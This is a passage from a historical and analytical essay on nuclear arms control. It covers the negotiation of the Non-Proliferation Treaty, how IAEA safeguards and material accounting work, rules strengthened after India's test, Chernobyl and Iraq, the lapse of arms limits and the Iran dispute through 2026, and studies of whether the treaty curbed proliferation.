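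India made the most persistent case against these terms. It had supported the idea of a treaty, and in 1965 it helped win a General Assembly resolution calling for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Indian diplomats argued that the final text lacked that balance because it stopped new countries from getting the bomb while the existing powers went on adding to their stocks, and because only the countries without weapons had to admit inspectors. They also objected that only nuclear-weapon states could carry out peaceful nuclear explosions.

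India also had a security reason for refusing to sign. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and would have denied India the same weapon, without firmly guaranteeing India's defence. Someone who thinks the world is safer without an Indian bomb can still find this complaint reasonable. India's critics could answer that refusing to sign also let India keep the option of building a weapon.

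The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. India, France, Brazil, Argentina and Spain were among those that abstained. Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions. France said it would not sign but would behave as if it had.

Rich allies of the United States objected to inspections on commercial grounds. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed inspections that would apply only to countries without the bomb, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, an account by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their industries and expose their secrets while American competitors escaped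 inspection. The United States offered to open its own civilian plants to the IAEA, but the agreement did not take effect until December 1980. The offer was meant to share the inconvenience of inspections and had little to do with preventing an American bomb.

Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out at first, and they included most of the countries people were worried about.

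### How the inspections work

A committee open to all the IAEA's members began meeting in June 1970 to decide what Article III would require in practice. The Americans and Soviets, whose own plants would be exempt, pressed for strict inspection. Japan and the EURATOM countries wanted the agency mostly to check the work of their own inspectors. After eight months the committee agreed that the agency would use each country's accounts of its nuclear material but also take its own measurements. The first inspection agreement to take effect was Finland's, in February 1972, 26.6 years after the New Mexico test.

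The committee's model agreement is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. Earlier inspections had covered particular plants or shipments. The IAEA describes the new approach as covering the full fuel cycle, from purified uranium to used fuel. Such "comprehensive safeguards" work roughly as follows:

1. The government sends the agency a list of all its nuclear material in peaceful use, normally within two months of the agreement taking effect. It also describes the design of each plant.
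2. The agency divides plants into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. A reprocessing plant might have one for incoming fuel, another for the chemical process and a third for the plutonium store.
3. Operators record each movement, and the government reports the changes every month. At intervals the operator also takes stock by measuring everything actually present.
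4. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records. They count and weigh items, use radiation detectors to check what is inside a container, and send samples to a laboratory.
5. Between visits, seals and cameras watch over material that ought to stay where it is. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows that somebody has.
6. The agency works out how much material is missing from each area and how accurate that figure is.

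Full safeguards under INFCIRC/153 begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, whereas Lilienthal's consultants had wanted them to begin at the mine. A government may also withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency.

Inspectors on routine visits can go only to agreed "strategic points". They must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice at most others, though they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also limits inspection time to at most 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. For a plant handling plutonium, the usual annual maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the larger of the amount of plutonium the plant holds and the amount it processes in a year, in kilograms.

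The agency may request a special inspection of other sites if a government's information seems inadequate, but its routine work concentrated on what governments had declared. A secret plant could therefore go undetected, a weakness the agency tried to fix in the 1990s.

### Why some plutonium is always missing

The central calculation is simple bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

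Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. It should end the year with 105 kg. If the operator finds only 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or one of the measurements may be slightly wrong. The difference between the expected and measured amounts is hardly ever zero, and it can be negative.

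At an ordinary power station this matters little. The fuel comes in solid assemblies, which inspectors can count, and they can seal the reactor between refuellings. The difficulty is at plants that handle material as liquid or powder. Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho. If the uncertainty in the annual balance is 1 per cent, a conventional figure for this kind of plant, it comes to

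8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so the plant cannot account for about ten significant quantities. Its accounts would look much the same whether or not 80 kg had gone missing.

A loss must be larger still to be detected reliably. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around the true value. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, the agency would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 130 kg. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if the thief took at least about 260 kg, or some 33 significant quantities. The agency could lower the alarm level, but it would then accuse more innocent operators.

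Better instruments help only in proportion to their gain in accuracy. In 1967 the IAEA tested its methods at a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, where ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel. Less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for. This was a good result, though from a single trial, but 0.3 per cent of 8 tonnes would still be 24 kg, or three significant quantities. The IAEA (2022) now publishes target values for the accuracy of each type of measurement, based on more than thirty years of its own results and the figures that governments declared.

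More frequent stocktaking also helps. In an average month the same plant handles about 670 kg, so a 1 per cent uncertainty is less than 7 kg. That makes a sudden theft of one significant quantity easier to detect, though not reliably. But someone could take a little each month, and the uncertainty over a year is larger. Random errors partly cancel, leaving about 23 kg, while a scale that always reads 1 per cent wrong leaves the full 80 kg, however often the operator takes stock. Emptying the pipes every month would also interrupt production.

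The agency therefore also relies on other measures. Cameras and radiation monitors can show whether plutonium has left by an unexpected route, even when nobody knows exactly how much is inside. Inspectors can check the pipework against the design before a plant becomes too radioactive to enter, and they can stay while it runs, as they did at West Valley. The formula in INFCIRC/153 allows up to about 2,700 inspector-days a year at a plant handling 8 tonnes annually, enough for nine people working full-time.

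These measures make theft harder to hide, but they don't reduce the margin of error in the 80 kg figure. Their value depends on whether the cameras cover every route and whether the operator has told the truth about the routes. The IAEA says in its glossary that it cannot provide absolute assurance, and that deterrence comes from the risk of early detection, which is essentially impossible to quantify. A government considering diversion wouldn't know the size of that risk either.

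Even prompt detection leaves little time to respond. A country that already has separated plutonium and a finished bomb design might need only weeks to make a weapon, not the year that Lilienthal's consultants had hoped for. If the IAEA's Board finds that a government has broken its agreement, the Board reports the case to the United Nations Security Council. During the Statute negotiations, the Soviet Union had proposed a reporting link to the Council, where it kept the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

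## 1974 to 2026: rules repaired after failures, and rules lost

Robichaud's advice not to despair over weak first rules depends on governments strengthening them when something goes wrong. Governments strengthened nuclear rules after India's test in 1974, the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, though the changes took between six months and eighteen years. Governments have also given up rules. By December 2026, no treaty limited the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons, and inspectors had not seen Iran's most dangerous uranium for almost eighteen months.

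### India's test and the exporters

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device under the desert in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, the reactor India had been planning when it fought the IAEA's inspection rules. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water. Both had received a promise of peaceful use, but neither had the right to inspect. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its word. Canada and India had already disagreed about what the promise allowed in 1971, when the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told Indira Gandhi that Canada would treat any explosion as a breach, and her government did not accept that reading.

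India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it didn't violate that either. The test showed that a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor on a vague promise. A supplier that insisted on more might lose the order to a rival. In these years France, also outside the treaty, agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology.

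Seven exporting countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published their guidelines in February 1978, three years and nine months after the test. Under the guidelines, a government may export items on an agreed list only if the buyer's government promises not to use them for any nuclear explosion, lets the IAEA inspect them and protects them against theft. Exporters should also show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

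The guidelines are a pledge, and they bind companies only where governments write them into their own export laws. They were also weaker than some members wanted. In March 1978 the US Congress required buyers of American nuclear exports to accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, not just the ones they were buying. France and West Germany resisted that condition, and the group adopted it only in April 1992, almost eighteen years after India's test. Meanwhile, Pakistan built an enrichment plant, using many ordinary industrial parts that were not on the list and centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

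In September 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 condition at the request of the United States. In return, India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its military ones closed. The deal brought more Indian plants under inspection than before. But the group had made its rules because of India, and the exemption showed other countries that a government could build a bomb, wait a few decades and get its nuclear trade back.

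### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government didn't tell its neighbours, and no treaty required it to. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

Experts meeting at the IAEA in the summer of 1986 drafted a treaty in four weeks. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature on 26 September and took effect on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires countries to promptly report any accident that could send significant radioactivity across a border, including when and where it happened. It doesn't require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear-weapon states said they would do so voluntarily. A companion treaty on emergency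 assistance took effect in February 1987.

No other international rule in the nuclear record came so quickly after the event that prompted it. The drafters could start from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had issued in 1985, and the treaty needed the consent of only three countries to take effect. Governments also gave up little secrecy by promising to report accidents, because their neighbours' instruments would probably detect a large release anyway.

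Rules on how to run reactors took much longer, because most governments regarded safety as their own business. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994 and took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. Members must keep their reactor regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes reactors, as Congress had done when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. They must also report on their own plants and answer other members' questions at regular meetings, but the convention provides for no inspectors or penalties.

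After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent large, lasting releases of radioactivity and that older plants be upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and other countries objected, and in February 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. A bad accident therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger rule, even when a treaty and a draft amendment already exist.

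### Iraq and the wider inspections

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted full inspections in 1972. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel and found none missing. In other buildings at the same centre, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium.

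Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they wished. That June, near Fallujah, inspectors photographed trucks carrying off huge electromagnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The magnets were parts of machines for enriching uranium by a method used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, which most experts considered obsolete. After the invasion, Iraq had also started a crash programme to make one bomb from the reactor fuel that the inspectors had been counting, but the war interrupted it.

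The inspectors had done the routine work set out in their agreement with Iraq. The agency had never used its power to request special inspections to search for a hidden plant, and it had little information about where to look.

The agency made some repairs under its existing powers. Until 1992 a government usually had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. The Board changed this to the time when the government decides to build. Other changes needed new legal authority, and the Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997, just under six years after the incident at Fallujah. In a country that accepts it, inspectors gained several powers:

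- They receive information on uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and on factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts.
- They can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection.
- They can go to places the government has not declared and take samples if they have doubts about its account.

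Sampling matters because enrichment leaves traces that are hard to clean up. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory can tell from a few microscopic particles how highly enriched the uranium is. In 2003 Iran let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran that it had just renovated, and they still found particles of enriched uranium that didn't match Iran's declarations.

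The protocol would probably have made Iraq's programme much harder to hide, especially the part at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have walked into the other buildings. It would have helped less with a remote plant that nobody suspected. Governments can also protect secret or commercial information during a visit, and none has to accept the protocol.

American export policy used to push countries to accept the Additional Protocol on inspections. In 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that doesn't require it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The association is a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The deal includes extra inspections, but only at sites where the two countries work together, and it opens a route for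 Saudi Arabia to obtain American enrichment technology.

### Limits on arsenals

The treaties limiting the arsenals themselves came out of long negotiations between Washington and Moscow, and no single failure prompted them. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a temporary freeze on missiles and a treaty on missile defences.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Main limit | What became of it |
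|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in October 1977 |
| SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in August 2019 |
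| START | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

The first of these limits took effect 27 years after the New Mexico test. It applied to launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile. Under the INF Treaty, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991 and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The Soviet Union had resisted such intrusive inspection when Baruch proposed it, and accepted it only four decades later under a very different leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

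The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries, those with nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48.

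The long list was meant to ensure that a test ban covered every country able to build a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. If the treaty had needed only three countries to join, as the Chernobyl convention did, it would have been in force since the 1990s, but without binding the countries that mattered most. Most governments have behaved as if it were in force. North Korea is the only country confirmed to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, although the United States now accuses China of having resumed testing.

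### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon found its plutonium did not match its declarations. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, a power it had neglected to use in Iraq. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

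That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since only one day of its old notice remained. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the IAEA had kept under seal for years. The rods held roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, at least three significant quantities. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

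North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed the danger of combining a right to peaceful nuclear technology with a right to leave. Inspections could only give warning. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action on the withdrawal. The treaty's members have never changed the exit clause or agreed on whether North Korea left lawfully. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) still includes North Korea in its total of 191 parties.

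### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and said that American missile defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. Inspectors could not settle the argument because the treaty's provision for inspections had expired in 2001. The United States also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August.

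New START expired. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 the two governments had used the one extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. President Putin later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a "better" agreement that would include China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of the first six months without the treaty, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

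No binding rule has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have expired in August. Talks on a successor had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote that month that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

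On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also had no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

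China has little reason to accept a common ceiling. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Xi gave one small sign of movement by not repeating China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, an omission the Arms Control Association noticed.

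Limits on long-range weapons had lapsed before without much harm. When the SALT I freeze expired in 1977 and START expired in 2009, the two governments were already negotiating a successor and said they would broadly keep to the old terms. In 2026 they were not negotiating. Neither is known to have announced a large increase, but both can put stored warheads back on existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. According to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state television, a Russian diplomat said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to missiles.

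### The 2026 review conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot expire in the same way. It originally ran for 25 years, but in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They still meet about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document by consensus.

In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. After four weeks of talks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put his fourth draft to the members. The main obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on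 its nuclear plants. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies, and the United States blocked the 2015 one over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East.

Even a successful conference would have changed little about disarmament, because Viet had already removed references to a successor to New START, a halt in producing fissile material and promises not to use nuclear weapons first in order to win agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded members that the treaty's obligations remain in force whether or not they agree on a document. But she warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected their own obligations, they should not assume others would keep meeting theirs. The next conference is in 2031.

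### Iran since the strikes

Iran is a member of the treaty and has a full inspection agreement. It also applied the Additional Protocol for some years, most recently under a 2015 deal with six powers to limit its enrichment. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month.

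The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left inspectors unable to track what those plants had produced. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. The agency has not checked it since June 2025, and Iran has not said what happened to it, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

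Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, but inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November, when the IAEA (2025) reported to its Board. All inspections stopped again in February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a second round of attacks. The IAEA (2026) told the Board in June that it had just made one routine visit, to the Bushehr power station. Bushehr was again the only place it inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

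The agency has also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors already have the right to check Iran's missing uranium, so a better-worded agreement wouldn't get them in. In Iraq before 1991, they had access but too few rights, a problem that a new protocol could help fix. The Western powers accuse Iran of stonewalling and say there is no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring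 cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran may well be using the threats as an excuse, since it had obstructed inspectors for years before anyone bombed it. But other governments could still take its complaint seriously, because inspections are supposed to reassure a country's enemies, and two nuclear-armed states attacked plants under inspection. Iran could leave the treaty on three months' notice, though its foreign ministry says it will honour its obligations for as long as it remains a member, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

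## What the late rules achieved

Governments and the public wanted the nuclear rules to stop the bomb from spreading, limit the arsenals and prevent nuclear war. The rules did much better on spread than on arsenals, and eighty years without a nuclear war are weaker evidence that they worked than people tend to assume. If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would be only the second country to do so in 56 years, but keeping members is just a means to the three goals. No country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. North Korea is a doubtful case, since American intelligence thought in the 1990s that it might already have one or two bombs.

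### Fewer nuclear states than forecast

Kennedy's warning was more conditional than the usual summary suggests. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might have to face 15, 20 or 25. Counting Israel, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

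He was answering a question about the stalled nuclear test ban talks, so he had a reason to stress the danger. He was also describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty four months later. The gap between his figures and the outcome therefore isn't a simple measure of what the rules prevented.

The secret study behind his remarks was more cautious, and its forecast was fairly accurate. Of the eight countries that McNamara thought might have the bomb within ten years, China and Israel built one in that time, and India and South Africa did so later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. The higher figures came from McNamara's further expectation, quoted by Asterisk, that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five, so that many more countries could afford one.

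Most forecasters of the time assumed that countries would build a bomb once they could. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making one once it was physically able to. That was roughly true of the three countries that then had the bomb, but it did not predict well what other countries would do. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear weapons. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory in 1991 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. Scheinman (2021), a former American ambassador for non-proliferation, notes that the number of nuclear-armed states had hardly changed in thirty years and calls this a remarkable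 accomplishment.

The forecasts failed because they treated technical ability as the main barrier to building a bomb. Their failure shows that many countries that could have built one chose not to, but it doesn't show that a treaty persuaded them.

### Did the treaty cause it?

Countries decide for themselves whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and those that don't want a bomb have the least reason to refuse. Members could therefore have a far better record than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 90 out of 100 countries don't want a bomb, and all 90 join. Of the ten that do want one, five join and five stay out, and all ten start weapons programmes. The treaty has stopped nobody, yet only 5 of the 95 members have a programme, compared with all 5 non-members.

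The treaty's effect is hard to measure because researchers can't observe a world without it, and governments didn't join at random. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some governments joined because they had no interest in a bomb, some because allies pressed them to give one up, and others inherited a promise that an earlier government had made and might have liked to break. Their public statements don't help much, because all of them have reason to say they had no interest in a bomb. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

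The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired member and non-member cases that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year and members had a 1.14 per cent chance. These figures apply to countries that faced a threat and had the means to build a bomb, so they don't describe the average member.

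If these yearly chances stayed constant for twenty years, about three in four non-members would start a weapons programme in that time, compared with about one in five members. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and the most important one, a government's private wish for a bomb, is also the one it has most reason to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be quite big to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

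Mark Bell is more sceptical about this kind of research. In a 2016 article he tested 31 variables that earlier studies had used to explain why countries seek the bomb. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, describe his three methods. He ran each variable through many versions of the statistical model to see whether its effect survived. He also fitted models to some of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. Finally, he used random forests, which split the data repeatedly to find complicated patterns that ordinary models miss. No variable consistently explained or predicted which countries sought the bomb, and elaborate models predicted little better than a very simple one.

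Bell points out that a cause can be real and still leave only a weak correlation, especially if it works indirectly or researchers have measured it badly, so his result doesn't show that the treaty is useless. Solingen and Malnight largely agree with his criticism but think he left out an important factor, whether a country's rulers want to open its economy to the world. Such disputes are hard to resolve because there are so few cases. Only ten countries have built their own bomb, and changing the start date of one or two secret programmes can alter a finding.

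### Sanctions, allies and cost

American sanctions have the opposite selection problem, which makes them look less effective than they are. The United States has imposed them on countries such as Pakistan and North Korea, which continued their weapons programmes. But a government that expects sanctions to hurt may never start a programme, and nobody counts that as a success for sanctions.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for countries that the threat of American sanctions had deterred from starting a nuclear weapons programme. He used statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. A 1976 law, for example, cut off aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without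 accepting full inspections. After that, by Miller's account, sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way but deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one, so only isolated governments with little to lose still tried.

South Korea and Taiwan had begun their weapons programs before the threat of sanctions was credible, and both relied on American protection. In January 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium plant under American pressure. Later that year, Taiwan promised to stop its own work, but Washington had to intervene again in 1988. Julia MacDonald reviewed Miller's later book for the scholarly forum ISSF and found his evidence on the role of sanctions convincing.

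If Miller is right, one of the more effective late rules was an American statute passed 31 years after the first nuclear test and backed by American money and troops. Its weakness was that Washington could relax it when other goals took priority. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 but resumed it in 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made Pakistan useful to American policy.

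Another explanation is that alliances did the most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a country wants the bomb only if it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. It also needs the opportunity to build one, and an enemy may attack a weak country without a protector before it finishes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Their theory fits West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build bombs but also had American forces on their soil. It also helps explain why India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs.

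Alliances can't be the whole explanation. Britain and France belonged to NATO when they first tested, though France openly doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for Paris. No other NATO member has built a bomb since the treaty, and Sweden, which had no formal ally, gave up its programme. The alliances and the treaty also worked together. The United States used its protection to press allies into joining the treaty, which they found easier to accept if their neighbours were making the same promise under inspection.

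Cost has put some countries off, but Pakistan and North Korea were both poor and still built nuclear weapons. The rules probably matter here mainly because they make a bomb slower and more expensive to build. A government that can't buy an enrichment plant openly has to set up a smuggling network, hide a factory from inspectors for years and risk losing its trade and aid.

The treaty and the rules around it may work better on newcomers than on countries that have already started. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research project in Washington, summarises a statistical study that treated starting a programme, getting a bomb and turning back as separate steps. The study found that the rules made countries less likely to begin a programme, but that countries which already had one were less likely to abandon it under the rules. The second result may partly reflect selection again, because governments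 that begin despite the rules are probably the most determined.

Their effect can also wear off. In data from 1968 to 2010, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow found that members were more likely to seek nuclear weapons when others had committed more violations recently. Each government gives up the bomb partly because it expects its rivals to do the same. The present dispute over Iran could therefore make the rules less effective well beyond Iran.

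No single study here is strong enough to show that late rules limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Together the studies make it likely, provided that "rules" includes the sanctions and alliances that gave the treaty its force. No one knows how many more nuclear states there would otherwise have been, but the four countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb are a more sensible starting estimate than Kennedy's 25.

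### The arsenals grew anyway

| Year | Event | Nuclear warheads in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First Soviet test | About 170 |
| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | About 38,000 |
| 1986 | Peak | About 70,300 |
| 2026 | New START expires | About 12,187 |

Nearly all the warheads in 1949 were American. The last two figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated Federation of American Scientists page, and include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Governments keep the exact numbers secret (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles*, 2026), and a simple count doesn't reflect large differences in explosive power.

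Slightly more than half of the growth in warheads up to 1986 took place before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The rest came after the superpowers had promised in that treaty to negotiate an early end to the arms race, and it continued through the SALT agreements, which didn't limit warheads. The American total was already falling by then, but the Soviet total more than tripled between 1970 and 1986. Without SALT the peak might have been higher, particularly if each side had built large missile defences and the other had added missiles to overwhelm them. But the number of warheads still nearly doubled under these rules, so it is hard to call them a success at limiting arsenals.

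The world total has since fallen by 83 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, although officials often credit arms control agreements. Some of the largest cuts were made without a binding agreement or inspections. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range weapons. START required both countries to cut their long-range missiles and bombers, and its inspections made those cuts easier to trust, but it didn't require either to dismantle warheads. The end of the Cold War probably did more than the treaties to reduce arsenals, since the same two governments had struggled to agree on far more modest limits ten years earlier.

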